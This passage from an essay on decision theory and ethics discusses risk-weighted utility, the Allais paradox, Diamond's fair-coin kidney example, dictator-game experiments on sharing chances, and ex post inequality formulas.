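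Suppose the chooser has an even chance of being Anna or Ben and uses r(p) = p². The value of an outcome is then the worse-off person's utility plus a quarter of the gap between them, which is the same as

¾ × (worse-off person's utility) + ¼ × (better-off person's utility).

An outcome with utilities 3 and 1 therefore scores 1.5, while one with utilities 4 and 0 scores only 1, although their totals are equal. Caution about risk thus leads to extra concern for whoever is worse off.

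McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, derive the same connection from a few axioms about how social judgements depend on individual ones. In the extreme case, where r(p) is 0 unless p is 1, only the worst-off person counts. They also reproduce the Allais pattern using four people in place of the tickets. With r(p) = p², the scores are:

| Utilities of the four people | Score |
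|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (5, 0, 1, 1) | 0.8125 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.3125 |

Whether it is better for the first two people to have 1 each, or 5 and 0, depends on how the other two are doing, even though the choice doesn't affect them. An egalitarian could defend this because equal shares for the first two make the whole group equal when the others have 1 each, but the group is unequal either way when the others have nothing. A utilitarian would object that the welfare of people unaffected by a choice should not influence it.

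The argument from risk to equality also depends on the attitude to risk it starts from. McCarthy and colleagues point out that the weighting functions with the best experimental support are S-shaped rather than convex. In a large population, applying these functions would mean preferring some transfers from well-off people to people who are even better off. Buchak can exclude such functions as unreasonable guides to choosing for others, but then the egalitarian conclusion depends partly on a judgement about which attitudes are reasonable and doesn't follow from people's actual attitudes to risk.

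### Objections to risk-weighting

There is a serious objection to using the theory for rescues. Suppose that all 500 people are equally likely to be among the 100 whom a smaller rescue would reach. Each person then has a 20 percent chance of surviving under Plan A, and a chance of 0.89 × 20 + 10 = 27.8 percent under Plan B.

So each of the 500, even the most cautious, has reason to prefer B, since each will either live or die and B gives them a better chance of living. A coordinator who chooses A therefore violates the ex ante Pareto principle. She guarantees that somebody will live but lowers each person's chance of survival.

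She could reply that losing all 500 people would be a special kind of disaster, perhaps because a whole village and its language would disappear. But this is a feature of the outcome, so expected utility theory can take it into account by lowering u(0), and that also makes C more attractive. To defend both of her choices she has to say that the guarantee has moral value even though none of the people at risk would want to buy it. (The objection doesn't apply if A would save 100 people whose names are already known. They would prefer A.)

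Another objection concerns repeated choices. A colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson turned down a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Risk-weighted utility seems to explain this well. If utility is linear in money and r(p) = p², a single bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25 dollars. Two bets together are worth −$12.50, three are worth about $9.38, and a hundred are worth more than $4,000.

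In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Johanna Thoma challenges this apparent success of Buchak's theory. People face risky choices throughout their lives, and someone who plans these choices together and sticks to the plan should evaluate each gamble as part of the whole series. As the series grows, risk-weighted utility theory recommends nearly the same choices as expected utility theory, so she should accept the single bet that Buchak's theory was supposed to let her refuse. Buchak could allow people to consider each bet on its own, but Thoma replies that a person's choices would then depend on how she happened to frame them, and the theory would no longer describe a steady attitude to risk.

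Hospitals and rescue services make thousands of similar decisions, so a service that refuses every slightly risky plan will almost certainly save fewer people over the years than one that accepts them. But pooling helps only when the risks are largely independent, so that successes make up for failures. It helps much less when one decision outweighs all the others, or when many plans would fail together, as they might in a pandemic. Thoma's objection is therefore weaker against caution about rare disasters than against caution about everyday risks.

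The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that Buchak's agents are really expected utility maximizers, because we can give each outcome a new utility that depends on the option it belongs to. Buchak answers with an option that has a 0.3 chance of utility 3, a 0.3 chance of utility 5 and a 0.4 chance of utility 6. Its risk-weighted value with r(p) = p² is 4.14. Pettigrew's method assigns the three outcomes new utilities of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4. Their expected value is also 4.14, but the best outcome now has the lowest utility. Subtracting 3 from all the original utilities leaves the person's preferences the same but changes the new utilities to 0, 2.2 and 1.2, which rank the outcomes in a different order. It is therefore hard to see what the new utilities measure.

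Pettigrew also treats the value of an option as an estimate of the utility it will produce. If one bet pays 100 units of utility on heads and another pays 100 on tails, an expected utility maximizer values each at 50, while someone with r(p) = p² values each at 25. However the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first person and 6,250 for the second. Buchak points out that this doesn't mean her agent will choose an option that is worse in every state. The argument also assumes that a value should be an estimate, and someone who gives extra weight to guarantees can reject that assumption.

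R. A. Briggs raises a more practical problem with Buchak's theory. In expected utility theory, one can calculate the value of part of a plan and reuse it wherever that part appears, but in Buchak's theory that value depends on the rest of the plan. Buchak maintains that her agents have other natural ways to simplify their decisions, though she accepts that the theory has drawbacks. Briggs also criticizes how the theory handles choices made in sequence, where violations of independence cause separate problems.

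### Why risk-weighting cannot favour the fair coin

Diamond's preference and the Allais choices do not have a common explanation, although both involve caring about more than the average value of the outcomes. Rank-dependent utility, which can explain the Allais choices, satisfies state dominance, so it cannot explain Diamond's preference, which violates state dominance.

If option X has an outcome at least as good as option Y's in every state of the world, then X is at least as likely as Y to reach any given level of utility. Since r is increasing, each improvement in utility gets at least as much weight in X as in Y, so X's total value is at least as high.

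Now apply the formula to the hospital's decision about the kidney. Giving it to Anna and giving it to Ben are equally good outcomes, so let both have social utility u. The value of the coin toss is

u + r(½)(u − u) = u,

which is also the value of giving the kidney to Anna. The weight r(½) multiplies zero, so it makes no difference how cautious or adventurous the hospital is.

A risk-weighted ranking can violate betweenness. When r is convex, it does so by ranking a mixture of two equally good options below both of them, whereas Diamond thought the mixture was better. With r(p) = p², for example, a guaranteed utility of 1 is as good as a 70.7 percent chance of utility 2, because 0.707² × 2 is about 1. A coin toss between these two options is worth only about 0.85.

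A ranking can also agree with Diamond and reject the Allais choices. One example is the rule that adds 1 to each patient's expected utility and multiplies the results. It ranks the coin toss higher. But if both patients are certain to end up equally well off, they have the same expected utility U, and the rule gives (1 + U)², which ranks lotteries by U. Among such lotteries, the rule satisfies independence, so it cannot produce the Allais pattern.

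Perhaps the hospital should apply risk-weighting to each patient's own prospect instead of to the social outcome. With r(p) = p², and utility 1 for a kidney and 0 for none, a half chance of a kidney is worth only a quarter as much to a patient as the kidney itself. The totals are then:

- Give the kidney to Anna: 1 + 0 = 1
- Toss the coin: 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5

So a hospital that adds up the value of the patients' prospects should refuse to toss the coin. Under the multiplying rule, it should now refuse too, because the toss scores 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.5625 and the gift still scores 2.

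If the hospital ranks options only by how good each patient's prospect is, it can still prefer the toss, but only if it is more averse to inequality than the patients are to risk. Each patient finds the toss as good as a guaranteed utility of 0.25. The hospital should therefore toss the coin only if it would rather give both patients 0.25 than give one of them 1 and the other 0, even though this halves the total. Buchak's rule for choosing behind the veil doesn't ensure this preference. If r(p) = p² both for the patients' own risks and behind the veil, the unequal outcome scores ¾ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = 0.25, so the toss and the gift are ranked equally.

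Some of the weighting functions that economists fit to real choices overweight small probabilities and underweight larger ones. A hospital that added up patients' prospects weighted this way could favour a lottery among many patients but oppose one between two. It is difficult to think of a moral reason for treating the cases differently. If a chance is itself a good, and each increase in it is worth less than the last, the sum favours tossing the coin for Anna and Ben, but this weighting reverses the risk-avoidant attitude that Buchak defends.

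### Aggregation without expected utility

The theorem that McCarthy and colleagues prove confirms part of this separation. They assume that one ranking of prospects applies to everyone, but they don't require that ranking to satisfy independence or any other expected utility axiom. Their three conditions on social judgements are:

- If each person faces the same prospect under two lotteries, the lotteries are equally good.
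- When everyone is certain to end up equally well off, the social ranking matches the individual ranking.
- In a mixture of two lotteries, swapping people's positions within one of them makes no difference.

These conditions imply that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its average prospect is at least as good as the other's. A lottery's average prospect is the prospect a person would face with an equal chance of being anyone in the population.

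Swapping Anna and Ben on tails turns a coin toss that gives Anna the kidney either way into Diamond's fair toss. By the third condition, the two tosses are equally good. But the individual ranking can be any ranking, including one with r(p) = p² that produces the Allais choices when everyone shares the same fate. A social ranking can therefore violate independence in Allais's way and still attach no value to fair chances.

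This consistency result gives no new reason to reject Diamond's judgement. Anyone who accepts that judgement will reject the third condition, because the swap is what gives Ben a chance.

The theorem also shows that Allais-type attitudes can conflict with state dominance. Take r(p) = p² again. An outcome with utilities (1, 0) is as good as one with (0.25, 0.25). But an even chance of (1, 0) or (1, 1) scores 0.5625, while an even chance of (0.25, 0.25) or (1, 1) scores 0.4375. Replacing (1, 0) with the equally good (0.25, 0.25) therefore makes the lottery worse. McCarthy and colleagues prove that if the social ranking also respects dominance, under some common background assumptions it must rank lotteries by expected total utility.

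Someone who applies Allais-type caution to social outcomes therefore keeps state dominance but will sometimes choose an option that gives everyone worse prospects, as with Plan A. If she instead applies it to individual prospects and accepts the three conditions, she has to give up state dominance. Neither approach gives her Diamond's preference for the coin.

### How often people make the Allais choices

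Allais thought that reasonable people could stand by the choices in his example, but economists have mostly used it as a test of behaviour. In the usual experiment, each participant chooses between A and B and between C and D, for money prizes. Choosing A and D is the Allais pattern, and the reverse pattern, B and C, violates independence just as much.

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". An earlier manuscript, with 83 experiments and 9,152 observations, lists the results separately. In most experiments, most participants made choices consistent with expected utility theory. The Allais pattern was about three times as common as the reverse pattern when the prizes were hypothetical, but slightly less common when they were real.

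Three experiments by John Conlisk from 1989 show how much the Allais pattern depends on the design of the experiment. He asked 236 people about hypothetical millions in Allais's original format, and 43.6 percent showed the Allais pattern while 6.8 percent showed the reverse. When he offered another 212 people the same prizes but described the gambles in three steps, 10.8 percent showed the Allais pattern and 17.0 percent the reverse. In a pilot with 49 people and small real prizes, the figures were 4.1 and 6.1 percent. Across all the experiments in their analysis, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that presenting the options as plain lists of probabilities, rather than in stages or as frequencies, makes the Allais pattern 13.5 percentage points more likely.

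The effect of the three-step version is evidence against treating the Allais choices as a guide to what people value. Breaking a gamble into stages makes it easier to see the part that the two options share, which is irrelevant to the choice under independence. Seeing this more clearly shouldn't change the mind of someone who cares about certainty for its own sake. But describing the gamble in stages may itself push people towards ignoring the shared part, so the effect doesn't show which of their answers is the considered one.

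Experience may matter too. In a 2005 experiment by John List and Michael Haigh, 43.3 percent of 30 students showed the Allais pattern, but only 13.0 percent of 54 professional traders did.

The way a gamble divides probability between the top and bottom prizes can even reverse the result. In Allais's example, switching from A to B shifts 11 percentage points of probability away from the middle prize, 10 to the top prize and 1 to the bottom. When experimenters divide the probability evenly, the reverse pattern is usually more common. Aurélien Baillon and colleagues (2016) used a roughly even division and real prizes of up to about $35. In one of their tests, where the top prize was about $23, 56.2 percent of 155 participants showed the reverse pattern and 3.2 percent showed the Allais pattern.

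No convex weighting function can explain those choices. If r is convex, lowering a probability from certainty reduces an outcome's weight at least as much as an equal drop from a smaller probability. Anyone who prefers C to D must therefore also prefer A to B. These results weaken the claim that Buchak's theory vindicates how ordinary people choose, but they don't refute the theory itself, which is about what is rational.

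People who make the Allais choices may also not be attracted by certainty. Stecher and two co-authors (2020) suggest that people are averse to receiving nothing, and call this aversion the "zero effect". Their experiments supported this explanation and gave weak or no support to a special preference for certainty. The moral counterpart would be a dread of saving nobody rather than a desire for a guarantee.

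Allais's other well-known example uses a common ratio. Someone might prefer saving 100 people for certain to an 80 percent chance of saving 150, but prefer a 20 percent chance of saving 150 to a 25 percent chance of saving 100. The second choice cuts both probabilities in the first to a quarter, so these preferences also violate independence. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reviewed 143 designs from 39 articles, with 14,909 observations, and again found that the effect depends systematically on the design.

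Some of the common-ratio effect may come from error. When the chances are small, the two options differ less in value, so people who sometimes make mistakes will make more of them. A group whose members all satisfy independence could then appear to switch towards the riskier option. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that avoided this problem by asking 900 online participants to put values on the gambles instead of choosing between them. Their valuations showed no systematic common-ratio preference, although the same participants did show the effect when they made ordinary choices.

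In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested whether people stand by choices that violate the standard axioms. Participants first said which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then chose between lotteries. When their choices conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed, the experimenters showed them the conflict and let them reconsider. Many participants wanted to follow these axioms and changed their choices to satisfy them.

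This is better evidence about considered judgements than a count of first choices, and for money it favours independence, but it doesn't settle the moral question. The experiments with the largest Allais effects used enormous hypothetical prizes, and Blavatskyy and colleagues found that larger prizes made the pattern more likely, whether the prizes were real or hypothetical. Decisions about hundreds of lives also involve very high stakes, and a coordinator may feel answerable to the 100 people she could have saved, whereas nobody feels answerable to a lost prize. She might keep choosing A and D after seeing the table of tickets, but she would still have to explain to the 500 why she had lowered their chances.

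## Experiments on fair chances and unequal outcomes

Diamond relied on a judgement about an imagined choice. A critic could doubt that many people share that judgement or would give anything up to act on it. Economists have tested these doubts by letting people divide chances of winning real money. Most of these experiments are versions of the dictator game, in which one participant, the dictator, divides something with a recipient who has no say.

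The results are hard to interpret because only one possible motive for sharing a chance, a concern for fair chances, supports Diamond's argument. Someone may also share a chance to make the result less unequal or to avoid being the one who decides.

### Sharing the chance of a prize

In *Dictating the Risk*, Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012) recruited 152 undergraduates at the University of Maryland and made half of them dictators. Each dictator divided 100 tokens with an anonymous recipient in six tasks, and a computer picked one task to pay out. In the task closest to Diamond's example, a single lottery decided whether the dictator or the recipient won $10. Each token was a 1 percent chance of winning, so giving one away cost the dictator 10 cents on average.

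Of the 76 dictators, 33 (43 percent) gave away some of their chance. Twelve (16 percent) gave exactly half, at an average cost of $5. Fifteen gave less than half and six gave more.

A dislike of unequal results can't explain these gifts. However the dictator divides the tokens, one person ends up with $10 and the other with nothing. If she gives away x tokens, expected utility theory values the division at

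(1 − x/100) × u(she wins) + (x/100) × u(the recipient wins).

If she even slightly prefers to win herself, this number falls with every token she gives, so she should keep all 100. If she prefers the recipient to win, she should give them all away. Rank-dependent utility has the same implication, because it also favours a higher chance of the better outcome. So a dictator who strictly prefers to give 50 tokens violates betweenness in the same direction as Diamond. She could still be an expected utility maximizer if she did not care who got the money, since every division would then be equally good. But it is hard to believe that many students in a $10 experiment were so indifferent.

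A substantial fraction of dictators also shared their chances in an experiment by Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), *‘Give me a chance!’*, even in a single draw that only one person could win. The experiment compared this with separate draws, which both people could win or lose, and varied the cost of sharing. The working paper *Social decisions under risk* describes versions with equal prizes, a larger prize for the dictator and a larger prize for the other player.

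If people share chances in the hope of an equal result, they should share more when the draws are separate, because both people may then win. The dictators in Brock and colleagues' experiment did not, giving an average of 16.3 tokens with separate draws and 18.2 with a single draw. Recipients, asked to guess, expected clearly more with separate draws (22.7 tokens) than with a single draw (15.7). Brock and colleagues treat the dictators' behaviour as evidence that people care about chances, but not as a decisive test, partly because a dictator with a separate draw never learns whether the recipient won.

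### Whether results matter too

In five of the six tasks, each token the dictator gave away cost her an average of 10 cents and raised the recipient's payoff by the same average amount.

| What the tokens gave the recipient | Average tokens given | Gave none | Gave exactly 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 21.1 | 50% | 22% |
| A chance of $10, while the dictator kept cash | 15.6 | 49% | 12% |
| A chance of $5, while the dictator kept cash | 15.4 | 39% | 12% |
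| A share of the chance of one $10 prize | 18.2 | 57% | 16% |
| A separate chance of $10 | 16.3 | 54% | 16% |

Dictators gave less when the recipient faced a risk and they did not, whereas dictators who cared only about average payoffs would have given the same amount every time. Concern about final inequality could explain this, since a recipient who wins $10 ends up better off than a dictator who kept $8. The $5 prize avoids that outcome, but it did not make people more generous. Among the dictators who gave something, the average gift was 25.5 tokens with the $5 prize and 30.3 with the $10 prize.

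In the $5 version, giving 50 tokens gave the recipient a 100 percent chance of $5, so dictators could guarantee an equal split, as in the cash version. Yet only 12 percent did so, compared with 22 percent in the cash version. Smaller gifts were much more common, with 37 dictators giving between 1 and 49 tokens, compared with 17 in the cash version.

Brock and colleagues suggest that some dictators were using "moral wiggle room", an idea from Dana, Weber and Kuang. A recipient who gets nothing can't tell whether the cause was a selfish dictator or bad luck in the lottery, and a dictator who gives a token or two can feel that she gave the other person a chance. Giving for these reasons is closer to avoiding responsibility than to fairness, so the 16 percent who gave away exactly half their chance of the single prize are better evidence for Diamond's view than the 43 percent who gave something.

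The dictators who gave more cash also tended to give more chances, even after the researchers excluded those who never gave anything. Brock and colleagues conclude that a combined concern for chances and results may describe behaviour best. Kota Saito later proposed a formula that combines the two. Brock and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues in which people could redistribute money after the risks had played out. The experiment gave evidence of a concern for fair chances, but participants still redistributed some of the money.

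Altruism may also explain why dictators share their chances. In *Social and moral distance in risky settings*, Koukoumelis, Levati and Nardi varied how socially or morally close dictators were to recipients. Reducing moral distance made dictators more likely to share their chances and made their gifts larger, while reducing social distance had less effect. A person who wants equal chances for everyone should not need to feel close to the recipient, so the researchers add altruism to their model, alongside concern for chances and results.

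### Two strangers and twenty tickets

A dictator has her own money at stake, so her choice mixes fairness with self-interest. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) studied people who, like Diamond's doctor, had nothing to gain from their choice.

In an illustration of the choice participants face, one of twenty lottery tickets, ten red and ten blue, will win a cash prize. Household A already holds all the red tickets, which it did nothing to earn, and the participant must divide the blue ones between A and an equally deserving household, B. Most people give all ten to B, so each household has a 50% chance of winning.

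The participant then learns that the winning ticket is blue, and may divide the blue tickets again. Most people now give five to each household. In the laboratory version, the most common pattern was to equalize chances before the colour was known and again afterwards, and it did not become less common with experience.

These choices cost the participants nothing, so they don't measure how much people would pay for fairness. They are also harder to interpret than choices in the dictator game, because an expected utility maximizer who thinks the two households equally deserving is indifferent between all divisions of the tickets and might choose the equal one because it looks tidy. An equal division is evidence against independence only if the person strictly prefers it. Andreoni and colleagues tested for strict preferences and found them in most participants.

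What the participants wanted is less clear. If they wanted each household to have an equal chance overall, the second division defeats their purpose. Household A wins whenever the ticket is red, and half the time when it is blue, so its chance from the start is

½ + ½ × ½ = 75 percent.

Andreoni and colleagues consider two explanations. Participants may want equal overall chances but be unable to resist dividing the tickets again once they know the colour, in which case they should welcome a way to commit to the first division. Or they may follow a simple rule of treating people equally at the moment of acting when those people's claims differ only through luck, in which case they should want to stay free to divide the tickets again.

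About 40 percent of participants strictly preferred commitment and about 30 percent strictly preferred flexibility, which seems to favour the first explanation. But participants who tended to switch disproportionately wanted flexibility, and commitment was most popular among those unlikely to switch. Many of them may just have wanted to avoid entering their choice twice.

The researchers also asked participants to make a complete plan before the draw. Someone who wanted equal overall chances would plan to keep the first division. Many participants instead chose equal chances at the start and gave instructions to divide their tickets evenly if one of them won. They asked for this second division in advance, so they were not giving in to temptation. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable preference for the simple rule.

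This result is awkward for both sides of Diamond's debate. Most participants preferred some divisions to others, although Harsanyi's formula implies they should be indifferent. But many knowingly chose a plan that gave one household three times the other's chance, so they were not trying to equalize overall chances. Whether it can be rational to divide the tickets again is a separate question about choices made in sequence.

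### Other reasons to toss a coin

A doctor might also toss a coin to avoid "playing God", as Epstein and Segal noted, or because she can't decide. Neither motive implies that Ben's chance has any value.

Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher, in *On the Difference between Social and Private Goods*, found that a large fraction of participants preferred randomizing to any certain outcome when their choice affected someone else's payoff. This was true whether or not the other person knew about the choice, so a wish to impress the recipient can't fully explain the preference, although people may also want to think well of themselves.

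Indecision is harder to rule out, because people randomize even when nobody else is involved. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had participants make the same choice twenty times at once, so that they could mix their answers. In every setting, a sizable fraction did so, including on questions where one option was stochastically dominant, meaning it gave at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff. Mixing on such a question is a mistake for anyone who wants more money, and it has nothing to do with fairness.

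Economists disagree about why people do this. In an experiment preregistered in June 2025, Adeney found that less than 15 percent of observations fitted a real preference for mixtures, while about 75 percent fitted choices with some randomness in them. But Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) argue that random error is not a sufficient explanation. Their participants chose repeatedly between pairs of lotteries, and neither difficulty nor mental load explained how often they randomized. They randomized more when conspicuous features of the lotteries favored different options, for example when the probabilities of the extreme outcomes conflicted. A dictator torn between $10 for herself and a fair split faces a similar conflict and might randomize because of it.

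Ismail and Peeters (2023), in *Social preferences and expected utility*, propose having a person make the same choice twice, with the same payoffs for herself. In one version the outcome also affects another person, and in the other she plays against chance alone. The difference in how she values an option between the two versions measures her concern for the other person.

Their example shows why the second version is needed. Suppose Alice, playing against chance, assigns utilities of 5 and 15 to two options but only 9 to a coin toss between them. The average is 10, so she dislikes randomizing. Now suppose another person is involved, and Alice loses 1 unit of utility whenever her expected payoff differs from theirs. The expected payoffs are unequal under both options but equal under the coin toss, so her utilities become 4, 14 and 9. Since 9 is the average of 4 and 14, her choices in this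 version satisfy expected utility theory, even though she cares about fair chances.

Conversely, someone who likes to randomize even in private will seem to care about fairness when she shares a prize. Ismail and Peeters prove that if a person satisfies expected utility theory in both versions, she cannot have a preference for equal expected payoffs. To show that fairness makes someone violate independence, an experimenter therefore needs to know how that person behaves when fairness is not at stake.

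People do not always like lotteries. *Rituals of Reason* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants chose a procedure for rewarding half of them. One option was an explicit lottery, and the other was equally unpredictable and had the same success rate but did not openly use chance. Participants tended to avoid the lottery, especially when the alternative resembled selection by merit. Someone who cared only about the size of people's chances would have been indifferent. Apparently people also care whether a procedure seems to give a reason for its result, even if that reason has no more to do with what anyone deserves than a coin toss does.

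### A test with an extra option

*Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (Hashidate and Yoshihara, 2026) offers a way to distinguish concern for fair chances from discomfort about making a selfish choice. It builds on an experiment by Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu (2025), in which 104 dictators assigned probabilities to different ways of dividing $10. In at least one of the four problems, 83 percent of them randomized. Saito's formula fitted 27 percent of the dictators, and Epstein and Segal's quadratic formula fitted 41 percent. Both formulas predict that a person will randomize over at most two options, but when there were three, 44 percent of dictators gave some probability to all of them.

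The experiment tested a principle called Regularity, under which adding an option can't make someone more likely to choose an existing one. Forty-two percent of dictators violated it. Hashidate and Yoshihara examine which existing option people become more likely to choose when another is added.

Suppose a dictator can either keep $10 or split it equally. The experimenter then adds the option of giving all $10 away. If the dictator judges fairness by expected payoffs, she could previously be fair only by choosing the equal split with some probability. Now she can also randomize between keeping everything and giving everything away, since an even chance of each gives both people $5 on average. She may therefore keep the $10 more often than before.

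Hashidate and Yoshihara's own model describes a dictator who wants money for herself but finds it uncomfortable to commit to a selfish choice when a more generous one is available. Randomizing eases the discomfort. If she regards giving everything away as the most generous option, adding it raises the standard against which she measures herself. Her probabilities then become more even, which takes probability from the option she favoured and can increase the probability of the equal split. They give a numerical example of each kind of dictator:

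| Probability of each choice | Keep $10 | Split equally | Give $10 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair chances, two options | 17.5% | 82.5% | – |
| Fair chances, three options | 39.9% | 33.1% | 27.0% |
| Discomfort, two options | 71.5% | 28.5% | – |
| Discomfort, three options | 48.3% | 32.2% | 19.5% |

In the discomfort model, adding another option can never raise the probability that the most selfish option is chosen. A rise would therefore refute that model and fit a strong concern for fair chances. At one point the paper describes such a result as refuting the fairness explanation, but its theorem implies the opposite. If the probability does not rise, the test is less informative, because a weak concern for fair chances can produce the same choices as discomfort.

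A dictator might also randomize less freely when she risks ending up with nothing. To separate this effect from discomfort, Hashidate and Yoshihara suggest starting with two options, ($5, $0) and ($8, $2), where the dictator gets the first amount and the recipient the second, and then adding ($5, $10). The new option is more generous, but the dictator's lowest possible payoff is still $5. If only her own risk matters, adding the option should have no effect.

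The 42 percent figure does not show which options gained. Filiz-Ozbay and colleagues' existing data could show this, but the test would not apply directly to the doctor with one kidney, because the discomfort model assumes a decision-maker who wants the money for herself.

### How common the preference is, and whether that matters

These figures depend heavily on the price of fairness. Most people equalized chances between two households when it cost them nothing, but when it cost $5 on average, about one dictator in six gave up exactly half her chance. One in six is a reasonable estimate of the share of those students who would pay $5 for equal chances, though some may have chosen 50 because it is an obvious number, and others may care about fair chances but not enough to pay $5. The share of Filiz-Ozbay and colleagues' dictators who randomized at least once, 83 percent, is a much worse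 estimate because it includes every motive for randomizing.

These numbers come from experiments with small prizes, so they do not show whether a doctor deciding who gets a kidney would care more or less about fairness. She might care more because so much is at stake for each patient, or less because getting the best medical result matters more to her.

These experiments make it hard to dismiss Diamond's judgement as a philosopher's quirk or merely a sensible precaution against corrupt officials. The students who gave away half their chance of $10 had no official to distrust, and the recipients never learned what the students had chosen.

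But even if everyone preferred the coin toss, Harsanyi could say they were all mistaken. Similarly, Ben's complaint about the doctor who goes by the alphabet is no weaker if most people fail to see it. And anyone who cites popular opinion in support of Diamond also has to accept other popular choices, including the second division of the blue tickets, which leaves household A with a 75 percent chance.

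An experimenter could get better evidence by applying Nielsen and Rehbeck's method to Diamond's case. Participants would choose, read the argument from independence, and then choose again. If most still preferred the toss, Harsanyi could no longer attribute their preference to inattention and would need to show what was wrong with their reasons.

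## Formulas that give weight to how chances are distributed

Someone who prefers to toss a coin for the kidney still has to decide how much a fair chance matters, for example whether she would toss it if Anna stood to gain twice as much as Ben. To decide such cases, she needs a formula, or at least a consistent ranking of lotteries. Economists and philosophers have proposed several formulas, but they disagree about whether to look for inequality in people's prospects, in their outcomes, or in both.

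### Three lotteries for two people

Three lotteries can distinguish most of the proposals. In each pair, the first number is Anna's well-being and the second is Ben's. Unless stated otherwise, both maximize expected utility on this scale, so an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth 2 to either of them.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| L2 | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| L3 | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |

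Harsanyi's formula with equal weights gives all three lotteries an expected total of 4. The choice between L1 and L2 is Diamond's example. L3 gives each person the same prospects as L2, but under L3 they always end up equal. In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) discusses the same lotteries with a prize of 1 and finds it intuitive that L2 is better than L1 and L3 is better than L2.

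State dominance implies that L1 and L2 are equally good, as it did in the kidney example. Anna and Ben are each indifferent between L2 and L3, so the ex ante Pareto principle implies that L2 and L3 are equally good too. Anyone who accepts the whole ranking therefore has to reject both principles or describe the outcomes differently.

The preference for L3 is also less secure when lives are at stake. If 4 means living and 0 means dying, exactly one person dies under L1 and L2, while under L3 there is an even chance that both die. Many people would rather accept one certain death than run that risk. Ralph Keeney, who studied this attitude in 1980, called it catastrophe avoidance. He proved that it conflicts with a concern for equal risks if the observer maximizes the expected utility of the number of deaths. If Anna and Ben face separate coin tosses, the chances of 0, 1 and 2 deaths are ¼,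 ½ and ¼. Moving from L1 to the separate tosses takes a probability of ½ away from one death and splits it equally between no deaths and two. Moving from the separate tosses to L3 does the same again. Because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, either both moves are improvements or neither is, so an observer who prefers the separate tosses to L1 must prefer L3 to both.

Fleurbaey suspects that the fear of joint losses is an illusion. It seems fairer to give n people a 1/n chance that they all win $10 than to give one of them $10 for certain. By the same reasoning, a 1/n chance that everyone loses $10 is better than a certain loss of $10 for one person, and death is only a bigger loss. He allows for exceptions, such as when the death of a whole population would prevent many descendants from existing. The analogy is reasonable for two unconnected patients but weaker for a flooded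 village, where the survivors would have a community to go back to.

### Inequality after the draw

An ex post formula evaluates each possible outcome first and then takes the average. Fleurbaey evaluates an outcome by its equal equivalent (often called the equally distributed equivalent), which is the level that would be exactly as good if everyone had it. Suppose the observer judges outcomes by adding square roots. The equal equivalent of (x, y) is then

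e(x, y) = ((√x + √y)/2)².

For (4, 0) this is 1, so the observer thinks 4 for one person and 0 for the other is only as good as 1 each. The expected values are:

- L1: 1
- L2: ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1
- L3: ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2

This is expected utility theory with e as the utility function, so the formula satisfies independence and state dominance. It ranks L3 above L2 but gives no value to Diamond's coin toss. An observer who cares only about the worst-off person assigns scores of 0, 0 and 2, with the same ties.

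Fleurbaey derives the general formula from two main conditions. The first is that replacing the outcome in one state with an equally good outcome makes no difference. The second concerns lotteries in which everybody is sure to share the same fate, and requires the observer to rank these by each person's expected utility. The proof takes two steps. By the first condition, one can replace every outcome with its equal equivalent. Everyone then shares the same fate, so by the second condition the lottery is worth the expected value of those equal equivalents. (The theorem also needs continuity and a condition that more for everyone is better.)

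His answer to Diamond begins with a device that has the winner's name written on it. An impartial observer doesn't mind whether the name is Anna's or Ben's. Covering the name shouldn't change her evaluation, because it would have been the same whichever name she had read. A coin toss is a device with a covered name, because the way the coin is thrown already determines who will win.

A supporter of Diamond can reject the step in which the name is covered. That step applies state dominance, the principle the example puts in doubt, to the two possible names. The two devices also differ, because a doctor who can read the name knows whom she is favouring when she decides to use the device. Fleurbaey partly concedes this. He notes that L1 would be worse if Anna won because she was the niece of the king's butler, so he adds that an earlier coin toss picked her. But then Ben has already had his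 fair chance, and Diamond's supporters would have no complaint about L1 either.

The formula's main drawback is that it can contradict a preference that everyone shares. Mongin and Pivato compare a coin toss between (9, 81) and (81, 9) with a coin toss between (25, 64) and (64, 25). Each person has an expected utility of 45 under the first and 44.5 under the second, so both prefer the first. But however the coin lands, the square roots of the two people's utilities add up to 12 under the first and 13 under the second, so the ex post formula ranks the second higher.

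It can even override a choice that affects only one person's prospects. Suppose Anna will get 4 on heads and nothing on tails. Ben can have the same, which makes L3, or nothing on heads and 5 on tails. He prefers the second, which is worth 2.5 to him instead of 2, and Anna's lottery stays the same. But his choice lowers the ex post score from 2 to 1.125, because one of them now gets nothing whichever way the coin lands.

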